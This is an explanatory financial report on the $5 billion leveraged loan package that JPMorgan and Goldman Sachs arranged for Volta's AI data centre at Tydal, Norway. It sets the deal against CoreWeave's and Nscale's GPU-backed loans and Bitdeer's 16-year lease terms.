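# JPMorgan's $5 billion debt package for Volta's AI data centre in Norway

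## The deal, the companies and the loan terms

In August 2026 the American bank JPMorgan Chase began approaching lenders about $5 billion of debt for Volta, a company founded that year to rent out computing power for artificial intelligence. Goldman Sachs joined, and the two banks sold the debt to investors on 15 October. The money is for a data centre at Tydal, Norway, which Volta leases from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer and plans to fill with about 36,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, has reportedly agreed to buy computing capacity there for six years.

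*JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that JPMorgan had started sounding out lenders. The bank that leads a debt package is mainly responsible for organising it. Nobody had yet lent Volta any of the $5 billion, so the August headlines made the deal sound further along than it was.

### The parties

Volta is the borrower and, through a Norwegian subsidiary, the tenant. It is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips and the computing built on them. It does not own the building, and it needs the loan to buy the chips. Volta's role is mostly to arrange the deal. Raghuram and Xu (2026), in *Investing in Volta*, describe a business that combines running a cloud service with assembling the credit support, equity and debt for each site. They work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake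 in Volta, so their praise is weak evidence, but the contracts support this part of their account.

The landlord is Bitdeer, a Nasdaq-listed bitcoin miner based in Singapore. Bitdeer (2026) announced in August that it had leased Volta 121 megawatts of IT capacity (the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead) for 16 years while keeping full ownership of the campus. Bitdeer still needed to spend about $500 million to finish the campus and planned to borrow for that separately. The reported uses of Volta's $5 billion do not include construction.

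Anthropic's part is less certain. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic will buy $10 billion of capacity over six years. Bitdeer described the end customer only as "a leading AI lab", and The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* found no public confirmation from Anthropic or Volta. The sum matches the $10 billion partnership with an unnamed lab for the Norwegian site that Volta announced at its launch, according to StorageReview's *Volta Comes Out of Stealth With a $10B AI Lab Partnership*.

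Nvidia makes the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models run) that Volta is buying, and it also owns shares in Volta. It took part in Volta's August funding round, according to Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Andreessen Horowitz on the round (*Latham Advises a16z on Volta's US$300 Million Series A*, 2026). So Nvidia stands to receive money that lenders advance to a company it partly owns. It does not appear to guarantee the debt, since Raghuram and Xu write that Volta arranged the Norwegian financing without a backstop from Nvidia or any of the giant cloud companies. Dell Technologies supplies the servers that house the chips, so some of the money for the chips presumably passes through Dell.

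JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs are the arrangers. They negotiate terms with the borrower, look for investors and earn fees. If the debt sells well, an arranger may end up holding little or none of it. JPMorgan also advised Volta on the lease, and Bitdeer expected JPMorgan affiliates to help arrange the bank guarantees behind Volta's rent.

The lenders are investors who buy pieces of the debt. Banks sold it as a leveraged loan, which is a loan that banks arrange for a heavily indebted or low-rated borrower and then sell to investors. The biggest buyers of such loans are CLOs, a type of fund explained below, according to Bloomberg's report of the sale, *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (The Business Times, 2026). Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly, also finance data centres. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the law firm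 White & Case, puts their usual charge at 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than banks ask for ordinary construction debt.

### How the money moves

Investors lend to Volta through the banks. The debt has two parts. Volta spends the larger one, a $3.7 billion chip loan, on GPUs, so that money goes to Nvidia and the server supplier.

Accounts of the $1.3 billion term loan differ. According to The Business Times, Volta will use it to make lease payments to Bitdeer, and it would cover a little over four years at the lease's average rate. According to *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, a report by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that draws on data from the loan-market service PitchBook LCD, the cash backs letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay Bitdeer if Volta does not. In that case, the money would stay in an account unless Volta failed to pay.

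The second version is probably right. Bitdeer announced in August that it expected letters of credit totaling about $1.3 billion, the same amount as the loan. 李 also gives the loan's formal name as a "term loan C", the usual market term for borrowing that provides cash backing for letters of credit. If the loan serves that purpose, the rent has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious source is Anthropic.

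Once the site is running, Anthropic pays Volta for computing. Volta uses that income to pay Bitdeer for rent and electricity, cover its own staff and running costs, and pay the investors interest and eventually repay their loan. The Energy Mag points out that Anthropic's contract with Volta and Volta's contract with Bitdeer are separate agreements of different lengths. If Anthropic stopped paying, Volta would still owe the rent and the debt. If Bitdeer delivered the halls late, Volta would have little computing to sell while interest built up on the money it had already borrowed.

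Lenders to a young neocloud closely examine its customer. Raghuram and Xu describe data centre construction as overwhelmingly debt-financed, with lenders relying on long-term contracts and wanting a creditworthy buyer. Volta has almost no trading history for them to study.

### Interest, discount and yield

Leveraged loans usually carry a floating rate, which moves with a benchmark. For dollar loans the benchmark is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. The borrower also pays a spread, a fixed number of percentage points added to the benchmark. Market reports often give spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so "SOFR plus 650" means SOFR plus 6.5 percentage points.

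A hypothetical company that borrows $200 million at SOFR plus 5 points pays 9%, or $18 million a year, when SOFR is 4%. With the spread unchanged, it would pay $16 million a year if SOFR fell to 3% and $22 million if SOFR rose to 6%. On a $5 billion debt like Volta's, each percentage point change in SOFR adds or removes about $50 million a year, unless the borrower has bought protection against such changes.

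Lenders can also earn money by handing over less than the borrower owes. Suppose investors buy the hypothetical $200 million loan at 96 cents on the dollar. The company receives $192 million but must repay the full $200 million, with interest on that amount. The $8 million difference is called the issue discount. Arrangers can increase the discount late in a sale if investors hesitate. Volta's banks did this, selling at 95 cents after first suggesting 97 to 98.

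A lender who wants to compare loans needs one number that counts both interest and discount. That number is the yield, and for leveraged loans the usual approximation is:

yield ≈ benchmark rate + spread + (100 − price) ÷ 4

Here the price is in cents on the dollar, and the four is the loan's assumed life in years. Leveraged loans often have terms of six or seven years, but borrowers tend to refinance sooner, so the market conventionally spreads the discount over four years. For the invented loan, the sum is 4 + 5 + (4 ÷ 4), or 10%.

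The lenders' actual return depends on when the company repays. If it repays after four years and SOFR does not change, a full calculation gives about 10.3%, slightly more than the shortcut, because the lenders earn interest on an outlay of only $192 million. If it repays after one year, they earn the whole discount in that year and make about 13.5%. Later repayment spreads the discount over more years and lowers the return.

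The approximation fits the figures for Volta. According to 李, early in the October sale the banks offered spreads of 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points, prices of 97 to 98 and yields of 11.21% to 11.75%. With a benchmark of 4.5%, the approximation gives yields of 11.25% to 11.75%.

### Who carries the risk

Before a sale begins, the borrower and the banks agree on what happens if investors don't want the whole loan. Under an underwriting agreement, the banks promise to provide the rest themselves. If investors want only $140 million of the invented $200 million loan, the banks must lend the other $60 million or cut the price until someone else will, absorbing any loss beyond the cut the borrower has agreed to accept. In a best-efforts sale, the banks promise only to look for investors. If there is a shortfall, the borrower must offer better terms, borrow less or give up.

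Banks normally underwrite an entire package like Volta's, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *不再兜底 高盛摩通拒絕承銷一筆SI晶片貸款*. Here they underwrote the term loan but offered the much larger chip loan on a best-efforts basis. They had reason to be careful, because JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to sell parts of the loans in a $38 billion package for data centres tied to the software company Oracle to others, according to a Financial Times account relayed in The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*.

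A letter of credit moves the risk of non-payment from a landlord or supplier to a bank. For example, a tenant that owes $2 million a month might give its landlord a letter of credit for $24 million. If the tenant stops paying, the landlord can claim up to $24 million from the bank, which then tries to recover the money from the tenant. Data centre companies use similar promises with other creditors. Bloomberg's *Blackstone’s QTS Asks Banks for $2 Billion to Guarantee AI Power* (2026) describes one operator asking banks to guarantee what it owes electricity utilities.

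A bank that doubts the tenant can ask for the full sum in cash before it issues a letter of credit, which leaves the bank with very little risk. But if the tenant borrows that cash, the risk passes to the lender. Volta is in this position if PitchBook's description of the term loan is right. If Bitdeer drew on the letters of credit, the banks could reimburse themselves from the cash, and the term loan's investors would have a $1.3 billion claim on a company that had just failed to pay its rent.

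Lenders limit such losses by taking security, which is a legal right to particular assets if the borrower defaults. If the invented company fails while owing $200 million, and its lenders seize chips and sell them for $120 million, they recover 60 cents on the dollar. They wait alongside the other creditors for the remaining $80 million. The protection depends on the resale price, and 李 notes that the value of used GPUs depends on demand for computing, how quickly newer chips arrive and whether a working second-hand market exists.

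Lenders in the wider leveraged loan market usually have security but still lose a lot when borrowers default. 李 cites Goldman Sachs strategists who expected about 5% of US leveraged loans to default in 2027, with recoveries of around 56 cents on the dollar. At those rates, a lender with a diversified loan portfolio would lose about 2.2 cents a year on each dollar lent, and part of any spread compensates for that loss.

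A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. On Moody's scale, Baa3 and above is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". BCR's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp* reports a loan to another neocloud. Moody's rated the loan Baa2, and the lenders have security over GPUs and over the income from a contract with an investment-grade customer. Lambda pays a spread of 3 points and sold the debt at 99.5 cents on the dollar, so by the approximation its lenders earn only about 3.1 points over the benchmark.

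Volta's loans had no credit rating when the banks sold them. The Business Times reports that the interest rate will change if Volta later obtains certain ratings. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, cite the credit-rating provision and the high interest rates as signs that lenders were nervous.

The missing rating matters most to CLOs. A CLO, or collateralised loan obligation, is a fund that buys many leveraged loans and pays for them by selling its own debt. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Warns Up to $150 Billion of Loans in CLOs* (2026) describes the result as bond-like products with differing levels of risk. For example, a CLO might buy $500 million of loans using $450 million from lenders and $50 million from shareholders. If the loans lose $30 million, the shareholders bear all of it. If they lose $60 million, the shareholders lose their entire $50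 million and the lowest-ranking lenders lose the other $10 million, while the highest-ranking lenders lose nothing.

The Business Times reports that as soon as the banks began to sell Volta's debt, CLO managers objected that it had no credit rating. They also disliked the size of the deal for a company that had never borrowed in this market. Investors in a CLO's safest debt accept a low return because rules restrict what the manager may put in the fund. Many of those rules are based on credit ratings, so a manager has limited room for an unrated loan, however high its yield.

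## How lending against AI chips developed, 2023 to August 2026

Volta's chip loan follows a pattern that lenders developed largely through loans to CoreWeave, a New Jersey neocloud that began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. CoreWeave arranged its first large loan against GPUs in July 2023. By the end of June 2026 it had $35 billion of total debt, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it planned to spend $35 billion to $39 billion that year on expansion. The spread on its chip-backed loans fell from more than 9 percentage points in 2023 to 2.25 in March 2026, but had risen to 5.5 by August, when JPMorgan began approaching lenders for Volta.

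### How a chip-backed loan works

Lending against AI chips starts with a customer contract. According to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, issued for its stock market listing in March 2025, nearly all the company's revenue came from contracts that typically last two to five years. Under these take-or-pay contracts, the customer reserves GPUs and pays for them whether or not it uses them. Customers had paid an average of 15% to 25% of the contract's value in advance. CoreWeave generally credits that money against the last months' bills, so a contract may bring in no cash just before it ends.

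The neocloud then sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract, buy the GPUs and borrow the money. The loan is usually a delayed-draw term loan. Lenders commit a total sum, and the subsidiary draws it in pieces as equipment arrives, often paying a fee of about 0.5% a year on the undrawn part. CoreWeave generally orders the equipment when it signs the customer, pays on delivery and takes about three months to install it. After that the customer pays monthly. The subsidiary covers its costs, pays the lenders and passes the rest to its parent. In early 2025 CoreWeave expected to recover the cost of its equipment in about two and a half years on average, though that figure counts customers' prepayments and leaves out interest.

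An invented example shows how the contract limits the loan. A customer agrees to pay $200 million a year for five years, and the chips and related equipment cost $500 million. Rent, electricity and staff take $60 million a year, which leaves $140 million. Lenders want that income to exceed the interest and principal due in the same period, and the income divided by those payments is called the debt service coverage ratio. At a ratio of 1.35, the subsidiary can pay lenders about $104 million a year, which supports a five-year loan of about $400 million at 9% interest. The neocloud has to find the other $100 million, perhaps from the customer's prepayment.

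Borrowers repay the principal on chip-backed loans gradually because the chips securing them lose value as they age, whereas most leveraged loans leave nearly all the principal until the end. CoreWeave's 2023 loan requires a quarterly repayment equal to the largest of three amounts. The first is set by a fixed schedule. The second is whatever reduces the debt to a level that the remaining customer contracts can support. The third, which applied from January 2025, is whatever reduces the debt to a level based on the chips' purchase price less depreciation.

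### What lenders can seize

If the subsidiary defaults, lenders can take almost everything it owns, including the GPU servers and its right to the customer's payments. They can also take the shares in the subsidiary, which lets them sell the whole business with the machines running and the customer still paying. That should raise more than an auction of used servers.

CoreWeave leases most of its data centres, so if lenders took over its chips, the new owner would need the landlord to keep providing space and power, and engineers who could run the machines. The credit rating agency KBRA lists the ease of replacing the operator among the factors that determine the quality of this kind of debt.

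Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more computing for the same money and electricity. A data centre with a fixed power supply can earn more by replacing old chips even if they still work. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, puts the average life of an AI chip at around seven years but notes that some people expect as little as three. CoreWeave's experience gives some support to the longer estimate, since it moved Nvidia A100 chips, an older generation, into new contracts after their original ones ended. But it did so while demand for computing was growing very fast, and a lender who has to sell chips will probably be selling in a worse market.

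A guarantee from the parent lets lenders claim against the parent as well as the subsidiary. In the invented example, the subsidiary still owes about $333 million after one year. If the customer fails and the chips sell for $200 million, lenders are short by about $133 million. With a full guarantee, they can claim that sum from the parent, competing with its other creditors. If the loan is non-recourse, they can claim only against the subsidiary and they bear the loss.

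Take-or-pay contracts protect lenders if a customer needs less computing than expected. They offer much less protection if the customer runs out of money. They also don't help much if the neocloud delivers late, because regular payments usually begin only when the capacity is ready.

### CoreWeave's loans

The lenders behind the $2.3 billion loan of 2023 were mostly investment firms. CoreWeave (2023) named Magnetar Capital and Blackstone as leaders, with funds from BlackRock, PIMCO and Carlyle among the others. They charged 9.62 percentage points over SOFR. The parent company, CoreWeave, guaranteed the debt, but its revenue in 2022 had been only $16 million, so the guarantee can't have added much security beyond the chips and the contracts. If CoreWeave repaid early during roughly the first three years, it would have to pay the present value of the interest the lenders would otherwise have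 earned, plus 1% of the sum repaid. That took away most of the benefit of refinancing at a lower rate.

In May 2024 Blackstone and Magnetar led a second facility for CoreWeave, of $7.6 billion. The spread on each piece ranged from 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the credit rating of the customer whose contract it financed. That rating also determined how much CoreWeave could borrow per dollar of equipment. Contracts with customers below investment grade could make up no more than 35% of the equipment's value or of the expected contract income. CoreWeave paid a 1.5% fee on each draw, which raises the lender's yield much as a small issue discount does.

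Banks had a larger part in CoreWeave's next loan, $2.6 billion borrowed in July 2025 for a contract with OpenAI. Morgan Stanley and MUFG led the loan, and JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and several European banks joined. CoreWeave announced a spread of 4 percentage points. The title of CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) indicates that the parent company again guaranteed the debt.

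CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 was the first chip-backed loan of this kind to receive an investment-grade rating. Moody's rated it A3, and DBRS gave it the equivalent A (low). Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) linked it to contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion. Part of the debt has a floating rate of SOFR plus 2.25 percentage points, and the rest has a fixed rate of about 5.9%, according to CoreWeave. The company could borrow about $7.5 billion at first, rising to $8.5 billion once the equipment was established in service.

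This loan is non-recourse. CoreWeave (2026) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the parent guarantees it only against specified "bad acts", which in such agreements usually include things like fraud. The subsidiary needs a coverage ratio of just 1.15. The loan matures in six years, but its weighted average life, the time the average borrowed dollar stays outstanding, is about 3.1 years because CoreWeave repays it along the way.

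Seven weeks later CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion at twice the spread. CoreWeave (2026) announced that it would use the money to serve two large customers below investment grade, and reported an unconditional parent guarantee and a coverage ratio of 1.35. Moody's rated the loan Ba2 and Fitch BB+, both in the upper part of the junk range. Investors still wanted more of the loan than was available, and the arrangers cut the spread by half a percentage point during the sale, to 4.5 points. CoreWeave called it the first publicly syndicated loan of its kind, meaning that the arrangers offered it to a broad group of investors who could trade it afterwards.

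By contrast, the terms of CoreWeave's August loan moved in the lenders' favour. JPMorgan and MUFG first offered $2.6 billion of debt at 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR and 99 cents on the dollar, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*. They later discussed terms of up to 5.5 points and 97 cents. By the four-year approximation, this raised the lenders' yield from about 4.5 to 4.75 points over SOFR to as much as 6.25. If CoreWeave draws the whole loan at 97 cents, it receives $78 million less than it owes, compared with $26 million at 99 cents.

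CoreWeave (2026) described the loan as "meaningfully oversubscribed" and presented the demand as a sign of confidence in GPUs. The loan may well have been oversubscribed, but investors who refuse a loan at 99 cents on the dollar may compete for it at 97 with a higher spread, so the change in terms is better evidence of what they thought of the original offer.

All six loans have much the same security, which is substantially all the assets of the borrowing subsidiary. The table gives the other main terms, with a dash where a figure is missing.

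| Date and size | Customers | Parent guarantee | Ratings | Spread, in points | Price, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, $2.3bn | — | Full | — | 9.62 | — |
| May 2024, $7.6bn | At least 65% investment grade | Full | — | 6 to 13 | 1.5% fee on each draw |
| July 2025, $2.6bn | OpenAI | Yes | — | 4 | — |
| March 2026, $8.5bn | Meta (reported) | "Bad acts" only | A3 / A (low) | 2.25, or about 5.9% fixed | — |
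| May 2026, $3.1bn | Two below investment grade | Full | Ba2 / BB+ | 4.5 | — |
| August 2026, $2.6bn | Anthropic and two trading firms (reported) | Yes | Ba2 / BB+ | 5.5 | As low as 97 (reported) |

### Nscale's loans

Nscale, a privately held neocloud that competes with CoreWeave, also got investment-grade ratings on two loans it closed in August 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. One provides up to $1.85 billion for chips and other equipment at a site in Ward County, Texas, and the other $1.2 billion for a site in North Carolina. Nscale did not publish the interest rates or the exact ratings, so the loans are of little use for judging how such debt is priced.

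The Texas site resembles Volta's in some ways. Nscale rents it from a bitcoin miner, Ionic Digital, and plans to fill it with Nvidia chips for one large customer, Microsoft, whose credit is about as good as any company's. Unlike Volta, Nscale also has a rent guarantee. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the rent during the first five years, which would cover more than nine-tenths of the rent for that period at the lease's average rate. The guarantee is for the landlord, but it also helps the lenders, because Nscale can't run the chips there if it loses the building.

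Nscale's North Carolina loan is also investment grade, but the company has not named a main customer there, so Microsoft alone may not explain both ratings.

Nscale had already borrowed $1.4 billion against GPUs in February for sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026) identifies Blue Owl as a lead investor and Goldman Sachs as the only bank structuring and placing the debt. So Goldman had some experience finding lenders for chips in Norway before the Volta sale. Nscale also had more equity behind it than a new company would, having raised $2 billion in March at a valuation of $14.6 billion. In July it added a $900 million revolving credit line.

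### What explains the price

The customer's credit appears to matter most. The best evidence is CoreWeave's 2024 loan, where the spread varies by 7 percentage points with the customer's rating, even though every piece of the loan has the same borrower, parent guarantee and lenders.

Friedman reaches a similar conclusion in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* by comparing the loans of March and May 2026. He argues that GPU debt is backed mainly by the customer's promise, while the chips set a minimum on what lenders recover. The May lenders had a full parent guarantee and a stricter coverage test, but still charged 2.25 points more than the March lenders, whose customer was investment grade. Friedman concedes that part of the gap may come from selling the May loan to a different group of investors. The loans also differed in size and contract terms, so the 2.25 points is a rough measure of how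 much the customer's credit affects pricing.

A stronger customer also lets the neocloud borrow more. In the invented example, $140 million a year supported a $400 million loan at 9% interest with a coverage ratio of 1.35. With a ratio of 1.15 and an interest rate of 6.25% (a 4% benchmark plus the March spread), the same income supports about $509 million, which is more than the equipment costs. Lenders may set other limits, but a neocloud with a customer like Meta could need very little money of its own, while one with a weaker customer would have to provide a fifth of the equipment's price itself.

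Contract length matters because a loan can outlast the income that supports it. The contracts behind CoreWeave's August loan average about three years, but the loan runs for about five. On CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type, the contracts lasted until the debt matured. If the customer in the example had signed for only three years, the subsidiary would still owe $181 million when the contract ended. It would then need to earn at least $163 million a year from renting out three-year-old chips to cover its running costs and loan payments. Rents could fall by about 19% before it could no longer cover both.

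The May and August loans have the same ratings, coverage ratio and guarantor, but the August spread is 1 point higher. Shorter contracts probably explain some of the difference. The change in customers may also have contributed, as may the amount of debt and equity CoreWeave was selling to investors. The company had raised more than $20 billion in 2026 by the time of the May loan, and more than $30 billion by August.

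A guarantee from CoreWeave, the parent company, would have added little to Meta's promise because CoreWeave's own credit was weak. S&P Global Ratings rated it B+, well into junk territory, in *CoreWeave Inc. Assigned 'B+' Issuer Credit Rating, Outlook Stable* (2025). According to tscsw's *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, Moody's equivalent rating in spring 2026 was B1, seven steps below the A3 it gave the Meta-backed loan. Many creditors also have claims on CoreWeave's guarantee. The newsletter longyield counts about $31.4 billion of the company's mid-2026 debt as recourse and $3.7 billion as non-recourse.

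The guaranteed loans in the table cost more than the one without a full guarantee because lenders ask for the parent's support when they doubt the contract, and a guarantee from a parent rated B1 only partly relieves those doubts. A guarantee from a newer neocloud reassures them even less. Friedman predicted in May that such companies would probably pay more than CoreWeave's 4.5 points, and in October Volta's banks initially offered its debt at 6.25 to 6.5.

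### Nvidia's coalition and the size of the market

On 10 August, the day CoreWeave announced its loan, Nvidia announced a plan to help its customers borrow on a much larger scale. Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR would seek $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Brush, King and Gillespie (2026), in *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment*, reported few details of timing or structure. Executives indicated that many deals already under way would count towards the total, so it is unclear how much of the $500 billion is new.

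A person familiar with the plan told Brush and colleagues that special-purpose companies would issue the debt, in amounts of up to tens of billions of dollars, and lease computing power to Nvidia's customers. That computing power would secure the debt, and if one customer dropped out, the company could lease the capacity to another. Lenders on CoreWeave's August loan are similarly relying on the capacity being leased again when the three-year contracts end, and they charged extra for that risk.

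Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that Nvidia might support up to 25% of a deal. The effect on lenders would depend on the form of that support. If Nvidia agreed to take the first losses, debt that relied on a weak customer could become much safer, and Friedman had named such credit support as a way for these loans to reach investment grade. But the protection has a weakness, because a slump in demand for AI computing would hurt the customers, the resale value of the chips and Nvidia's own business at the same time.

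Some investors already worried that Nvidia was propping up demand for its products by financing the buyers. Felix Wang of research firm Hedgeye told Brush and colleagues that the plan in effect makes Nvidia's chips cheaper without really cutting their price, and makes future demand more sensitive to credit conditions. Nvidia had also been discussing support for OpenAI at a planned data centre in Ohio, including as much as $250 billion to backstop leases and $350 billion to finance chip purchases.

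Forecasts of total spending vary widely, partly because they cover different years and costs. Cleary Gottlieb cites a McKinsey projection of nearly $7 trillion of spending on data centres by 2030. Goldman Sachs analysts expected $5.3 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, up from $4.5 trillion before companies reported first-quarter 2026 results. The largest technology companies can pay for much of this spending from their profits.

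Morgan Stanley's forecast is a closer measure of how much the industry needs to borrow. The bank expects $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres through 2028, of which $1.5 trillion would have to come from outside investors after the big cloud companies have used their own cash. Some of the outside money would be equity, so borrowing should be lower. Even if Nvidia's coalition raised the full $500 billion in that time and all of it was new money, it would cover only a third of the $1.5 trillion.

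## The Norwegian site and its lease, March to August 2026

Volta leases halls at Ås in Tydal, a mountain municipality of about 770 people in central Norway, 25 kilometres from the Swedish border. Bitdeer mined bitcoin there until 2026 and began converting the campus for AI before it had a tenant. Bitdeer's lease with Volta sets 31 December 2026 as the target date for handing over the first half.

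### From bitcoin to AI

According to Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026), Tydal Data Center dates from 2021 and Bitdeer bought it in 2024. The sellers were Lars Naas and Haakon Bryhni, a professor at Oslo Metropolitan University who still chairs the company. In Viseth's *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt* (2026), Bryhni said that Norway's wealth tax forced him to sell, because the data centre had become so valuable that his tax bill was several times his salary. Much of the public information about the site comes from him, and he has an interest in presenting it favourably.

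Bitcoin mines and AI data centres both need a lot of electricity in one place, and the grid connection is often the hardest part to get. The buildings have less in common, partly because AI chips give off so much heat in so little space that they generally need liquid cooling. An interruption can also set back a long AI training run, whereas a miner that switches its machines off for an hour loses an hour's income.

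Tydal already had some of the necessary equipment. Bitdeer (2025) said on an earnings call in late 2025 that its Norwegian team had designed the site with AI in mind, including liquid cooling and a sturdier electrical system. The substation draws on 18 hydropower generators and one wind farm. In w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026), Bryhni also mentions two grid connections, which should help the site keep running if one fails.

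Bitdeer had decided on the conversion by the time of that call, but not on whether to sell computing itself or offer colocation, in which a landlord provides space, power and cooling and the tenant brings the computers. It reported that enquiries from possible tenants had jumped since July 2025, when Stargate Norway, a data centre project with OpenAI as a planned customer, became public.

By 30 March 2026, Bitdeer had settled mainly on colocation. That day it announced that a contractor, Data Center Installations, would finish converting the campus for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, perhaps as early as December (Bitdeer, 2026). The contractor appears to belong to Sparc Group. Bitdeer says the group has more than 1,000 employees in Sweden and Norway and has bought over 90 firms in trades such as ventilation and electrical work.

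The conversion was a risk for Bitdeer, because it meant giving up mining income at Tydal and the company would not sign a lease for another three months. By summer, Bryhni's team had removed the bitcoin machines, according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026). By August, Bitdeer had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the site, counting both the original mine and the AI work.

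### 180, 133 or 121 megawatts

Reports give three different capacities for Tydal, and all three are correct. The whole campus can draw 180 megawatts from the grid. Volta's lease covers four existing halls that can together draw 133 megawatts, and Bitdeer is keeping the other 47 for its own AI business. Of Volta's 133 megawatts, 121 reach the computers and 12 go to cooling and other overhead. Bitdeer (2026) gave most of this breakdown on its August earnings call, after an analyst who thought the site had 225 megawatts asked why Volta had not taken all of it.

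Bitdeer expects the site to have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1. PUE is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power that reaches its computers, so a data centre with no overhead would score 1. The site's figures agree with Bitdeer's estimate, since 133 divided by 121 is about 1.1.

The 121 megawatts matter most to Volta and its lenders because they limit how many chips the halls can run. Divided among about 36,000 GPUs, they allow roughly 3.4 kilowatts per GPU, including power for the other processors and networking equipment. Volta probably can't add many more chips at Tydal without some of Bitdeer's 47 megawatts. Haris Basit, Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, said in August that Volta was interested in expanding the relationship, but that Bitdeer would weigh this against other options.

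### How the lease took effect

The two sides signed the lease on 29 June, but it did not take effect that day. Bitdeer (2026) announced the signing without naming the tenant or giving any terms, and warned that the lease depended on conditions outside its control, including the tenant completing arrangements with its customers and suppliers. Those arrangements presumably included Anthropic's contract and the supply of Nvidia chips.

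This condition protected Volta, which might otherwise have owed years of rent on a data centre with no customer. But it meant Bitdeer had to keep building in July without knowing whether it had a tenant. Bitdeer expected the lease to take effect within a month, and on 4 August, five weeks after the signing, it named Volta and published the terms.

The tenant is Volta's subsidiary Volta Tydal AS, and the landlord is Bitdeer's subsidiary Tydal Data Center AS. The lease runs for 16 years, over which Bitdeer expects about $4.7 billion in revenue. *Lowenstein Represents Bitdeer*, by the landlord's law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a single eight-year extension that would bring the total to $8 billion. Volta can leave at the end of the tenth year. Bitdeer aims to deliver the capacity in two equal phases, on 31 December 2026 and 31 March 2027.

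Bitdeer called the $4.7 billion "contracted", but the right to leave makes part of it uncertain. Bitdeer's shares rose 23% before the market opened on 4 August and then fell back, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026).

Asked why Bitdeer had picked such a young company, Basit cited Volta's financing, its customer and the commercial terms. He also stressed that Bitdeer needed a tenant that could line up a customer, chips and money quickly, because the site would be ready within months.

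The Norwegian news outlet Digi.no valued the lease at 55 billion kroner for 16 years and nearly 76 billion with the extension. The larger figure matches $8 billion at about 9.5 kroner to the dollar, but the smaller one is wrong. At that rate, the $4.7 billion for the 16-year lease is about 45 billion kroner, the value Evertiq gives.

Bryhni told Viseth that Volta would invest 500 billion kroner, or more than $50 billion. That figure is probably about ten times too high, since Volta's debt totals $5 billion, a little under 50 billion kroner. Bryhni's figure also works out to about $1.4 million for each of the 36,000 chips, compared with roughly $100,000 per chip for the chip loan.

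### What Volta pays

Rent of $4.7 billion over 16 years averages about $294 million a year. For 121 megawatts of IT capacity, that is about $202 per kilowatt per month, which matches the figure in Bitdeer's announcement. This rate is based only on the power that reaches the computers, and would be about $184 if based on the full 133 megawatts.

Under what Bitdeer calls a "modified gross" lease, Volta pays a combined charge for rent and services and reimburses Bitdeer separately for electricity. At full load the leased halls would use about 1.17 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would cost Volta nearly $12 million annually. The price of power does not affect Bitdeer's profit, but it may affect Volta's unless Anthropic has agreed to pay for electricity separately.

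The combined charge rises by 3% a year, so Volta pays less than the average at first and more later. If Volta had all the capacity from the start, the first year's rent would be:

$4.7 billion × 0.03 ÷ (1.03¹⁶ − 1) ≈ $233 million

The same method gives the rent for later years.

| Year of the lease | Rent for the year | Rent per kilowatt of IT capacity per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $233 million | $161 |
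| 5 | $262 million | $181 |
| 10 | $304 million | $209 |
| 16 | $363 million | $250 |

The announced value of the extension supports this estimate. If rent keeps rising at 3%, another eight years add $3.3 billion and bring the total to $8.0 billion.

Rent stays below its 16-year average until the ninth year. Over the first six years, the reported length of Anthropic's contract, Volta would owe about $1.5 billion, some $250 million less than if it paid the average rent each year. Rent for 2027 should be even lower, at about $204 million, if Volta starts paying for each half of the capacity on that half's target delivery date.

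If Volta leaves after ten years, Bitdeer will have collected about $2.7 billion. The other $2 billion, more than two-fifths of the headline figure, depends on Volta choosing to stay, unless the lease imposes a large fee for leaving.

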